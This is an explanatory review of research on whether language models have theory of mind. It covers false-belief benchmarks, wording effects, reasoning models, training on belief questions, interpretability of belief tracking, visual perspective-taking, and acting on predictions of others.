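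The eight stories are not equally good tests. In one, Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, so she has no reason to believe it contains either food, but the method only compares "popcorn" with "chocolate". *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Ullman also worked from just two of Kosinski's 40 tasks. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tried the alterations on more of the stories. When the containers were transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time.

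The next year James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false belief, indirect requests and misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann mention the objection that many of these tests had probably been in GPT-4's training data. *ToMBench* (2024) avoided this by using new questions, and GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall against 86.1% for people. GPT-4 still beat people on the false-belief questions, in which one person often moves something without another knowing. Familiarity with that plot would help a model on these questions in particular.

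Strachan's team also gave altered stories to people, who did worse on them than on the originals. So a lower score on altered stories doesn't show a lack of theory of mind. But the models did significantly worse than the people, and a difference in how far scores drop is stronger evidence than a drop alone.

### Does the model understand transparent bags?

A model that understands minds well enough might still fail the transparent-bag story because it knows too little about plastic. Hu and colleagues make the more general point that an altered story is usually more complicated than the original, and that a model can fail because of any of the added complications.

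In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) spelled out one inference at a time to find the step that GPT-4 was missing. In one of their 14 stories, a transparent container of ice cream has a label that says "jam". Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers asked about each version of each story 20 times. Guessing would score 50%.

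| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the container is "transparent") | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| Adds that anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

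Explaining the material made no difference, so the word "transparent" was not GPT-4's main difficulty. GPT-4 improved most when told that Anna recognised the contents. The sentence about visualising is almost identical and also mentions what is inside, so most of the improvement from 56% to 90% must come from the meaning of "recognises". GPT-4 usually stopped giving the standard answer once it had the missing information, which counts against the idea that it was only matching plots.

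Keller and Eisenmann take these results as evidence that many errors on altered stories come from a weak understanding of the world, not from an inability to represent beliefs. That reading is too generous to the models, because GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at something knows what it is, and psychologists count an understanding of perceptual access as part of theory of mind. The sentence that helped most also states what Anna knows, so GPT-4 no longer had to work it out. Poor physical understanding can't easily explain GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark, who only had to remember where he had put a cat.

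### A test with balanced wording

Eight stories can show that wording sometimes misleads a model, but not how much of an ordinary score depends on it. The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues gave to 41 models are better suited to this. They consist of 12 stories in 16 versions each, because the researchers varied four things independently:

- whether the character sees the object move
- whether the last sentence says where he "thinks" it is or where he "looks for" it
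- which place the story names first
- which place it names last

In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge. Because David takes a drink from the fridge, the story mentions each place twice, so a model can't answer the belief question by counting mentions.

The other simple shortcuts get only half the passages right. One is to always name the first place. Another is to give the start location after "thinks" and the end location after "looks for". The second is right if David was out and the passage says "thinks", or if he was watching and the passage says "looks for", and wrong in the other two cases.

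A model could still use one shortcut, naming the start location whenever somebody is away during the move, without checking whose belief the sentence is about. Asking about Marta's belief as well, as Ullman did with Mark's, would reveal this. Without that question, a low score on the 192 passages is more informative than a high one.

The human answers came from 613 people, who each read and completed one passage. As half of the passages involve a false belief and half a true one, accuracy can be turned into a measure of how much the character's knowledge affected the answers:

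difference in start-location answers between false-belief and true-belief passages = 2 × accuracy − 1.

This assumes that the answers divide evenly between the two halves, so the human figure is approximate.

| | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.7% | 65 points |
| Best model | 74.5% | 49 points |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% | 13 points |
| Always naming the start location | 50% | 0 points |

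All 14 models that were reliably sensitive to what the character knew moved in the right direction. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) added about 8 percentage points of accuracy. But a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 did best, ahead of a version more than twice its size. Seven more models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to the character's knowledge but scored only 57.8% to 73.4%.

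The low scores don't seem to come from the unfinished-sentence format. For the 21 models trained to follow instructions, the researchers also phrased each passage as a question. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

Trott and colleagues then asked whether the statistics of language could account for the human answers. If they could, a model's log-odds for a passage should predict what people choose, and adding whether David saw the move should not improve the prediction. Adding this information improved the prediction for all 41 models.

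The best model's log-odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. Only about three people read each passage on average, so chance had a large effect on the human result for each passage, and even an excellent model of human judgement would fall well short of 100%.

### "Thinks" and "looks for"

Ullman's cat stories already contain a hint that the verb matters. For each story, Ullman recorded how likely GPT-3.5 was to name the cat's original place after "thinks that the cat is" and after "will look for the cat". The original place is wrong in all four:

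| Altered story | After "thinks" | After "will look for" |
|---|---|---|
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark tells John about the move by telephone | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The wrong answer was more likely after "thinks" in all four stories. Four stories and one model are too few to establish a pattern, but Trott and colleagues found the same effect in most of the models they tested, and then in people.

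They explain this by the difference between "think" and "know". Saying "David knows the wine is in the garage" commits the speaker to the wine being there, but saying "David thinks the wine is in the garage" does not. A speaker who was sure the wine was there could have said "knows", so "thinks" weakly suggests that David is wrong. "Looks for" has no such contrast, so "thinks" makes a reader more inclined than "looks for" does to expect a mistake and to name the place where the object used to be.

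In people, the odds of naming the start location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after "looks for". Suppose David watched Marta move the wine, and one reader in ten would still name the garage after "looks for". Nearly one in four would then name it after "thinks". This example assumes, as the researchers' analysis did, that the verb has the same effect whether the belief is true or false. The researchers did not report separate figures for true-belief passages.

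For the median model, the odds were about 2.9 times as high. In a few models the verb had the opposite effect, and in others its effect was far stronger than in people. Its effect in people was stronger than in about half the models. The effect of the character's knowledge, however, was larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

The models learned only from text, so if they are as sensitive to "thinks" as people are, text contains enough information to produce that sensitivity, and people could have picked it up from language alone. The same argument doesn't work for knowledge, since no model reached the human level despite training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People must either use something besides the statistics of language, such as their experience with other people, or learn much more from the same amount of language.

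The verb effect is probably easier to learn because a model can learn from which words occur together that "thinks" often comes with doubtful claims. To use David's knowledge, it has to keep track across several sentences of who was in the house when the wine moved, and apply this to a sentence about David. Larger models were better at using the character's knowledge, so still larger ones might close the gap. But the verb effect was also stronger in larger models, so the ability doesn't simply replace the shortcut as models grow.

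People use surface cues too. The verb swayed the 613 participants, but their answers still differed by about 65 points depending on what the character had seen, in a test where the verb gave no overall advantage. So a verb effect is not evidence that a person or a model can't attribute beliefs. Both should be judged by how much their answers depend on the character's knowledge once the wording is balanced, and by that standard the best of the 41 models was some way behind people.

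The effect also distorts the results of tests that don't balance the wording. Many of these tests include only false beliefs and ask where a character "thinks" something is, so the verb pushes both people and models towards the right answer.

### Models that reason before answering

The 41 models were all fairly small. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested stronger ones, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. These are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their thinking before they answer. All three got full marks on the standard false-belief test. The researchers then wrote new versions of Ullman's altered stories, in case the models had seen the originals, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. An answer could earn half marks if it was nearly right, or if the model corrected itself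 when asked why. Averaged over two questions per story, some of the scores were:

| Altered story | Claude | Claude without reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent shoebox of toys with a shoe label | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| He put the toys in and wrote the label himself | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| He hears about the move by telephone | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
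| A flower moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These models handle most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed on, and reasoning clearly helped Claude. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that a man who had just put toys in a shoebox would believe his own false label, because reading it would override his memory. It changed its answer when the researchers asked why.

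In the last flower story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, so the correct answer was the suitcase. Claude followed the familiar plot instead, calling the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and choosing the chest.

But the story is part of the problem. In Ullman's version, the returning character "looks around the room". De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out and kept the one saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Some people would surely answer "the chest" too, but the researchers didn't test any people. They defend the models slightly differently, arguing that the change seems trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. That may be right, but the story doesn't test it. A better version would say that Adu looks around and sees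 the flower, much as Pi and colleagues did with the ice cream. GPT-3.5 failed a transparent-container story even when Ullman had John look around carefully, but GPT-5 might pass.

De Haan and colleagues also discuss results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, on a reworded version of an older set of belief questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, can spend more or less effort on an answer:

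| Effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

Extra reasoning made o3-mini almost perfect on false beliefs but sharply lowered its accuracy on true ones, leaving the average unchanged. The model seems to have become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, not better at telling whether they are. A test of only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, erred in the opposite direction, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. Extra reasoning didn't have the same effect on the larger model o1, where it raised accuracy on true beliefs from 37% to 49% and left accuracy on false beliefs close to 100%.

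Children who have just learned to pass the false-belief test also start to fail true-belief versions. The cause may be different in language models, but in both cases a perfect false-belief score can hide a new kind of mistake.

Newer tests suggest that the familiar stories have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions of 46 kinds. On the kinds used in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy for most questions was between 90% and 100%. On the new kinds, it varied widely and was often below 60%. The models did worst on questions about what someone else perceives, with a median of about 20%. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%, and the models must have favored wrong options over the right one.

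GPT-5.1's score may be slightly inflated, because it generated most of the questions and the researchers revised or dropped those where its answers disagreed with the human annotators'.

The October 2026 review *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the performance of the strongest models as brittle. The models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to the format can make them fail.

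### Training a model on belief questions

Models that do badly on altered stories might improve if they are trained on more stories. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They used reinforcement learning, which gave the model a reward for each correct answer and a small one for using the required format. They trained it on every combination of three sets of belief questions, with 900 examples from each set, and then tested it on questions from those sets and on others it had not been trained on.

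| Test | Before training | After training on that set alone |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM (conversations that people join and leave) | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| HiToM (stories built from templates) | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| ExploreToM (stories written to be difficult) | 57.5% | 85.1% |

The researchers never trained the model on a fourth set, OpenToM. Its score on that set was 59.2% before training and between 56.9% and 61.8% afterward, depending on the combination of training sets. Training on one set sometimes lowered the score on another. For instance, training on ExploreToM reduced the FANToM score from 27% to 14.5%.

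The HiToM results suggest what the model was learning instead. First-order questions ask where someone thinks an object is. Fourth-order questions ask where one person thinks that a second thinks that a third thinks that a fourth thinks it is. Most people would find fourth-order questions much harder, and the untrained model also did worse on them, scoring 34.2% compared with 65.8% on first-order questions. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order, which it had not been trained on.

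A model that was learning to reason about beliefs should not find the most complicated questions the easiest. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had found a pattern in the templates that works better at higher orders. They don't identify the pattern, but a belief nested through four people changes only if all four know about a move, so the answer may often be one of the object's early locations. A model could learn to name an early location without following anyone's beliefs.

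That would also explain why training on fourth-order questions alone reduced accuracy on first-order questions from 65.8% to 35%, because the character in a first-order question has often seen the later moves.

Larger models or more varied stories might produce an ability that carries over, and 900 examples per set is not many. The model could also have raised its FANToM score a lot just by reversing a bias, because the questions have two possible answers and its initial 27% was well below the 50% expected from guessing.

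But the model's new skill didn't even carry over to other questions about the same kind of conversation. Sarangi and Salam asked it to list the characters who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question. It was right 43% of the time before training and 40.9% of the time after, although it had learned to answer the two-option questions almost perfectly.

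## From what a character saw to what the character believes

Sarangi and Salam's model got better at belief questions without getting better at listing who knew what. To answer a belief question without a shortcut, a model has to record what happened, identify who witnessed each event, and infer each character's belief from what they witnessed.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, used a story that goes roughly like this. Ella and Lucas are in the cellar, where some boots are in the cupboard. Lucas leaves for the porch. Ella then moves the boots to the pantry. A model could answer questions about it as follows:

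| Step | Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Where are the boots now? | Pantry | Pantry |
| Witnesses | Who saw Ella move them? | Only Ella | Only Ella |
| Belief | Where will Lucas look for them? | Cupboard | Pantry |

This model correctly inferred that Lucas missed the move but didn't use that inference in its last answer. Someone who saw only the last answer couldn't tell how far the model had got. A right answer can also mislead if the model tends to choose the first location anyway.

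### Asking about the witnesses separately

Jung and colleagues gave eight models 600 stories of this kind, along with written conversations that people join and leave. In one task, the model had to name everyone who perceived each sentence of the story. In another, the researchers supplied the correct names and then asked the belief question. Some of the results for the false-belief stories were:

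| Model | Names who perceived each sentence | Answers the belief question | Answers it with the correct names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6% | 27.7% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 29.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3% | 12.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 32.0% |

Claude 3 Sonnet fits the pattern in the boots story. It usually identified who had seen what, but mostly failed the belief question even when the right names were in its context. The researchers concluded that models of the time were fairly good at working out what characters had perceived but poor at inferring beliefs from it.

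Llama-3 doesn't fit the pattern, because the correct names cut its score from 80.3% to 32.0%. True information about who saw what shouldn't make a belief harder to work out, but the researchers supplied it as a long list in computer notation, with names attached to every sentence, and Llama-3 may have had trouble with the format. So the last column partly measures how well a model handles the list.

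Jung and colleagues also deleted every sentence that the character hadn't perceived. Claude 3 Sonnet then scored 98.7% on the false-belief stories and Llama-3 scored 98.0%. The researchers took this as a sign that models struggle to ignore irrelevant information. But once the sentence about the pantry is gone, the story places the boots only in the cupboard, and a model can answer by reporting where they are. It doesn't have to separate Lucas's view from the reader's, because the program that deleted the sentences already did.

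Across the eight models, accuracy at naming perceivers did not correlate significantly with accuracy on belief questions, but with only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant. A model can also name perceivers correctly for most sentences and still get the one that matters for a belief question wrong. The full boots story has 12 sentences, so a model that gets the perceivers right for 11 of them scores 92%. If its one error is on the sentence about moving the boots, it will probably get Lucas's belief wrong as well.

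### The same steps in newer models

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026), Yin, Guo and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with much stronger models. They recorded simulated people moving around a house, handling objects and sending each other messages. At 218 points in these records, they asked the models where the objects really were, what each person had found out about the objects' locations, and where each person now believed them to be. They also asked about each person's beliefs after giving the models the correct evidence for that person.

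| Model | Real locations | What each person found out | Beliefs | Beliefs, with evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1% | 33.8% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3% | 42.3% | 62.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

All of these models kept track of the house itself, and Gemini also did almost everything else right. For Claude and the larger Qwen model, much of the difficulty lay in working out who had learned what, since their belief scores rose by 21 and 29 percentage points when the researchers supplied that information. Jung and colleagues had found the main weakness one step later. (The Qwen models answered without written reasoning and the commercial models with it, so the differences between those groups aren't only about size.)

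The scores don't show that models go through the steps in order. Both Qwen models did better on beliefs than on the evidence the beliefs rest on. One reason is that the evidence question requires listing every location a person ever learned, including those that later information replaced. Yin and colleagues say that their categories locate errors in behaviour and are neither modules inside a model nor a ranking by difficulty.

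A model can also get a good average belief score while failing on false beliefs. Of the 2,852 beliefs in the household test, 1,446 were up to date, and in another 1,159 cases the right answer was that the person didn't know. Only 247 were out of date, like Lucas's belief about the boots.

| Model | Up to date | Person doesn't know | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80% | 46% | 40% |
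| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Claude's most common mistake was to attribute a belief about an object's location to people who had no idea where it was. The standard false-belief test would not detect this mistake because its main character always has a definite belief.

In a second test, Yin and colleagues used the calendars of five people who learn of changes at different times. In the cases where news spread privately, a program that copied the true calendar for everyone would get 98.5% of the entries right, but none of the out-of-date entries. Claude got every person's beliefs right in all 825 cases on which the researchers compared the models. So the same model can look perfect or mediocre at attributing beliefs, depending on whether the beliefs are about meetings or household objects.

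### Beliefs that change

Once a character learns something new, a model may lose track of what the character believed before. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this with conversations in which someone changes their mind. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then finds out that it needs 24 hours' notice. Six fairly old or small models averaged 63.9% on what a person believes after such a change, but 27.7% on what the person believed before it, close to the 25% that guessing would score.

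Llama 3.1 8B scored just 12.1% on questions about earlier beliefs, so something was drawing it to a wrong option, most likely the newer belief. The researchers suggest that recent information crowds out older information, as it can in human memory. But another language model wrote the conversations, and language models checked the questions. Without human scores, it's hard to know how many of those questions about earlier beliefs are clear.

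In most of these tests, anyone who sees or hears a fact believes it, but real evidence can be less convincing. *MuSeToM*, a benchmark from November 2026, therefore tests whether models can judge if a new perceptual cue is strong enough to change what a character already believes. It covers six senses, all described in text. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) point out that formal accounts of theory of mind have generally taken beliefs as given. They propose a model of how beliefs form from a person's history of access to information.

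### Belief questions paired with questions about events

A model that fails a belief question may be unable to reason about beliefs, or it may just have lost track of a long story. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) tried to separate these problems with StorySim, a program that generates stories about people walking between rooms. People in the same room see where anyone who leaves goes next. Because the program controls who meets whom and fills in the rest at random, the stories are very unlikely to be in a model's training data.

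Each story in the main comparison has 100 events and comes with a pair of questions that share an answer. The belief question might be "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matching question about events is where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. A third version replaces the people with objects that someone moves around.

Every model, including GPT-5.4 and models from the Qwen 3.5 family, did better on questions about events than on questions about beliefs. GPT-5.4, released years after GPT-4, scored only nine percentage points higher on the belief questions. Replacing the people in the story with objects made little difference to most models, so the presence of people didn't make the task hard. Twelve students averaged 96% on StorySim's belief questions, so the questions are at least answerable.

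The two questions differ in more than belief, though. The question about events mentions the moment when Bob, Charlie and Alice were together, so the model only has to find that moment. To answer the belief question, the model has to work out that this moment matters. The gap between the scores therefore reflects the difficulty of both finding the relevant witnesses and deriving the belief.

Getachew and Saparov also conclude that a model's score on events sets an upper limit on its score on beliefs. That is true of the totals but not of individual stories. GPT-5.4 got 19 of the 100 questions about events wrong but answered the belief question correctly in 10 of those 19 stories. With six possible locations, guessing would get only about three right. The wording may be the cause, because everyone starts out together in the hallway and "in the same room" could refer to more than one moment.

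Some wrong answers had nothing to do with beliefs. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and DeepSeek R1 sometimes ran out of space while reconstructing the story. When o3-mini failed on these nested beliefs, it often named the first place where the characters had met. The researchers also varied how long after the last sighting a character made an unseen move, and found no clear tendency for models to name the most recent location. Nguyen and colleagues found otherwise, although their questions were about beliefs the person had since given up.

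### What models learn first

If tracking events is a step towards attributing beliefs, models should learn to track events first. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested this on copies of models that developers had saved at many points during training. The tests used the 192 passages with balanced wording, including the one in which Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge.

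The study compared two families of models. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Olmo2 models have 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens in the main stage of training. No Pythia model did reliably better than chance on the belief passages, and neither did the smallest Olmo2 model. The two larger Olmo2 models improved, but only towards the end of the main stage.

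So a model seems to need both size and a lot of training text. But Pythia and Olmo2 also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the amount of text.

The researchers then added questions about the facts of each story:

- where the object was at the start
- where it was at the end
- who put it in the first place
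- who moved it to the second place

Olmo2 13B learned to answer both location questions earlier than the belief questions, and stayed more accurate on them. The location questions have opposite answers, so a preference for one of the two places couldn't produce this result. The model also became good at naming the person who moved the object, but this is weaker evidence, because it tended to name that person even when asked who had originally put the object in place. It favoured Marta over David throughout training, and a model that always answered "Marta" would get one of these questions right and the other wrong.

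Rivière and colleagues also asked what Marta believes, a check that the 192 passages lacked. Marta moved the wine, so she knows it's in the fridge whether or not David was watching. Yet Olmo2 13B gave more weight to the garage when David had been away during the move than when he had been watching. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the verb "thinks" also pushed the model towards the garage, more than twice as much as David's absence did.

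So some of the model's success with David may come from favouring the old location whenever anyone misses the move. Changes late in training also suggest this. As Olmo2 13B improved on false-belief passages without "thinks", it suddenly got worse on true-belief passages with "thinks", and a general shift towards the old location would cause both changes.

Later training to follow instructions and give preferred answers helped Olmo2 13B most on the false-belief passages without "thinks", but it didn't remove the effect of the verb.

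### What the order of learning can show

Olmo2 13B did not answer belief questions well until it could identify where the wine was. If it had done so earlier, tracking facts could hardly have been a step towards attributing beliefs, so the result gives some support to the idea of separate steps.

However, a single capacity can produce the same order if one of its tests is easier than the other. Children learn to add two-digit numbers before four-digit numbers, but this doesn't show that the two are separate abilities. The location questions may be easy belief questions, or the model may improve on both kinds as it gets better at reading. Rivière and colleagues mention another study of Olmo2 in which the model learned grammar much earlier than it succeeded on belief questions, but that doesn't make grammar a special component of theory of mind.

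A more convincing test would be to take a half-trained model, train it only to track events, and see whether its answers about characters' beliefs improve more than those of a copy trained on something unrelated. A larger improvement than the copy's would suggest that tracking events supports reasoning about beliefs. If event-tracking improved and the answers about beliefs didn't, that would be evidence that the two abilities can develop separately.

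Olmo2 13B could often say where David believed the wine was, but not that he had put it in the garage, which is why he would believe it was there. This is hard to explain if the model follows a strict sequence of steps from what a character saw to what he believes. Either the model has the information about where David put the wine but can't report it when asked directly, or its answers about his belief don't depend on that information.

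### How a model connects a character to a belief

One way to look for separate steps is to examine a model's internal activity. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this mainly with Llama-3-70B, whose weights are openly available. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Bob or Carla believes a container holds. Unless the story says otherwise, neither character can see what the other does, so the right answer about the other's container is "unknown".

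To answer that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, the model appears to do the following:

1. It gives each character, container and drink a label for its place in the order. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the second drink. This binds the character, object and state together.
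3. When it reaches a question about Carla and the cup, it looks back for the drink stored with the same two labels, and retrieves the label "second drink".
4. It uses this label to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers call each act of retrieval a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other half to find the coat later.

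They tested this account by copying the model's internal activity from a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, into the original story. When they copied activity from the late layers, the answer to the original question changed from "coffee" to "tea", so the copied activity contained the word itself. When they copied it from the middle layers, the answer became "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story, as tea is in the second, but it isn't the right answer to either question. The copied activity must therefore have contained the label "first drink". This result would be hard to explain if the model were only associating names with nearby words.

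Sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" were added to the stories to test how the model handles perceptual access. The model creates another label for this sentence and uses it to look back for information about the person Bob can see. Copying the model's internal activity from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The information appeared first in the sentence about who could see whom and reached the question several layers later.

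This supports treating perceptual access as a separate step, at least in these stories, since the researchers could change it without rewriting the events. It gives less support to treating belief as a separate step. When the characters can't see each other, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", and the same lookbacks would work for both. The model may be using a general method for remembering which things go together.

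The stories also leave out the hardest parts of the boots story. They state who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to work it out from who left the room. Nothing changes after a character has seen it, so no belief goes out of date. The researchers report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, a set of more natural belief stories, and that they found it in two other models. But their main experiments used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so those experiments can't show which step fails when a model gets a belief wrong. Because the stories have only two characters, the researchers also couldn't be sure what information the visibility label retrieves.

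It would be interesting to look for lookbacks in Olmo2 13B. The leak from David to Marta may happen because the model records that someone was absent but doesn't bind the absence to David.

### Judging viewpoints in pictures

In pictures, the model has to work out perceptual access from where people are and which way they face. Psychologists distinguish two levels of this skill. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see an object, and level 2 is judging how it looks from their position. Two people facing each other across a 6 on the floor can both see it, but one of them sees a 9. Children master level 1 earlier. Level 1 is what matters for Lucas and the boots, since his belief depends on whether he saw them being moved, not on his viewing angle.

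*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares level 2 perspective-taking with reading people's intentions. The 100 intention questions mostly show everyday scenes. The 241 viewpoint questions show a doll looking at a group of cans and ask how the cans look to the doll. All 37 models beat chance on intentions, but none did on viewpoints. Larger models were better at intentions but not at viewpoints. The correlation between the two scores was 0.03.

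That correlation is weak evidence of separate abilities, because every model fails one of the tests. If nobody in a class can do any algebra, their algebra marks won't correlate with anything. With only 37 models, a correlation of 0.03 is also compatible with true values from about −0.30 to 0.35. The researchers acknowledge that everyday scenes probably resemble the models' training data more than dolls and cans do. They doubt that poor visual perception explains the failures, because the models scored below chance instead of near it, as if they were reporting their own view.

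*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in 103 models, using a test called FlipSet. Each photograph shows a card with a short string on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side. The model chooses which of four options the monkey sees. The models chose the answer marked correct, here "18", only 9% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched the camera's view.

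They asked 24 of the models two simpler questions about the same photographs. The models scored 90.4% on whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26.1% on what the characters look like when rotated, and 10.3% on the full task. The researchers conclude that models have the necessary skills but can't combine them. However, 26.1% is hardly better than guessing, so the average model had little skill at rotation.

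The marked answers are also questionable. In the scene as described, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back, so it would see blank paper, or a mirror image if the print showed through. The marked answers show the card's characters upside down, as they would look from across a table if the card were lying flat. The camera's view is wrong whether the card is upright or flat, so the bias towards it is real, but the accuracy figures are hard to interpret.

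Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, tested both levels with pictures of a person seen from above and a letter or number on the floor. They varied the angle between the person's view and the model's. Two of the four OpenAI models they tested did as follows:

| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
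| o4-mini: can the person see it? | 99% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| o4-mini: what does the person see? | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini: can the person see it? | 40% | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini: what does the person see? | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |

GPT-4o-mini mostly answered from its own viewpoint, which is nearly right when the person faces the same way and wrong when they face the other way. The reasoning model o4-mini did well at level 1. At level 2, it did best when the person's view was opposite to its own and worse at the angles in between. A rule such as "turn it upside down if the person is facing me" would produce this pattern without any general ability to take another person's viewpoint.

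In early trials, the models had trouble seeing which way the person was facing, so the researchers drew an arrow to show it. The level 1 scores therefore measure what a model concludes when it is given the line of sight, not whether it could have worked out the line of sight from the person's head or eyes. The results on gaze suggest that many models couldn't have.

Prunty and colleagues also adapted a task in which a director stands behind a grid of objects and asks for one of them, such as the smallest star. Some compartments have solid backs, so the model has to ignore any star that the director can't see. The models received each grid both as a picture and as a text diagram. They were more accurate with text, so part of the difficulty was in reading the picture. But they struggled with the same kinds of request in both versions, particularly those that used left or right from the director's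 point of view.

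## Acting on what another agent knows

When the director behind the grid asks for the smallest star, a helper who knows which stars the director can see still has to use that knowledge to pick the right one. Tests based on false-belief stories usually leave out this step, because they ask only what a character believes and don't require acting on the answer. Someone trying to help Anna might correctly say that she believes her key is in the drawer, but still let her search there without telling her it is in her brother's coat.

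Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's actions to them. They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. Testers usually assume that a person who can predict someone's next move will act on the prediction, but a language model may not.

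In their simplest test, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured how well each model acted by its regret:

regret per round = average score of the best possible play − average score of the model.

Against an opponent that always plays Rock, always playing Paper averages 1 point a round and choosing at random averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1.

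| Player | Correct predictions of the opponent's move | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program with a table of past moves and rewards | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

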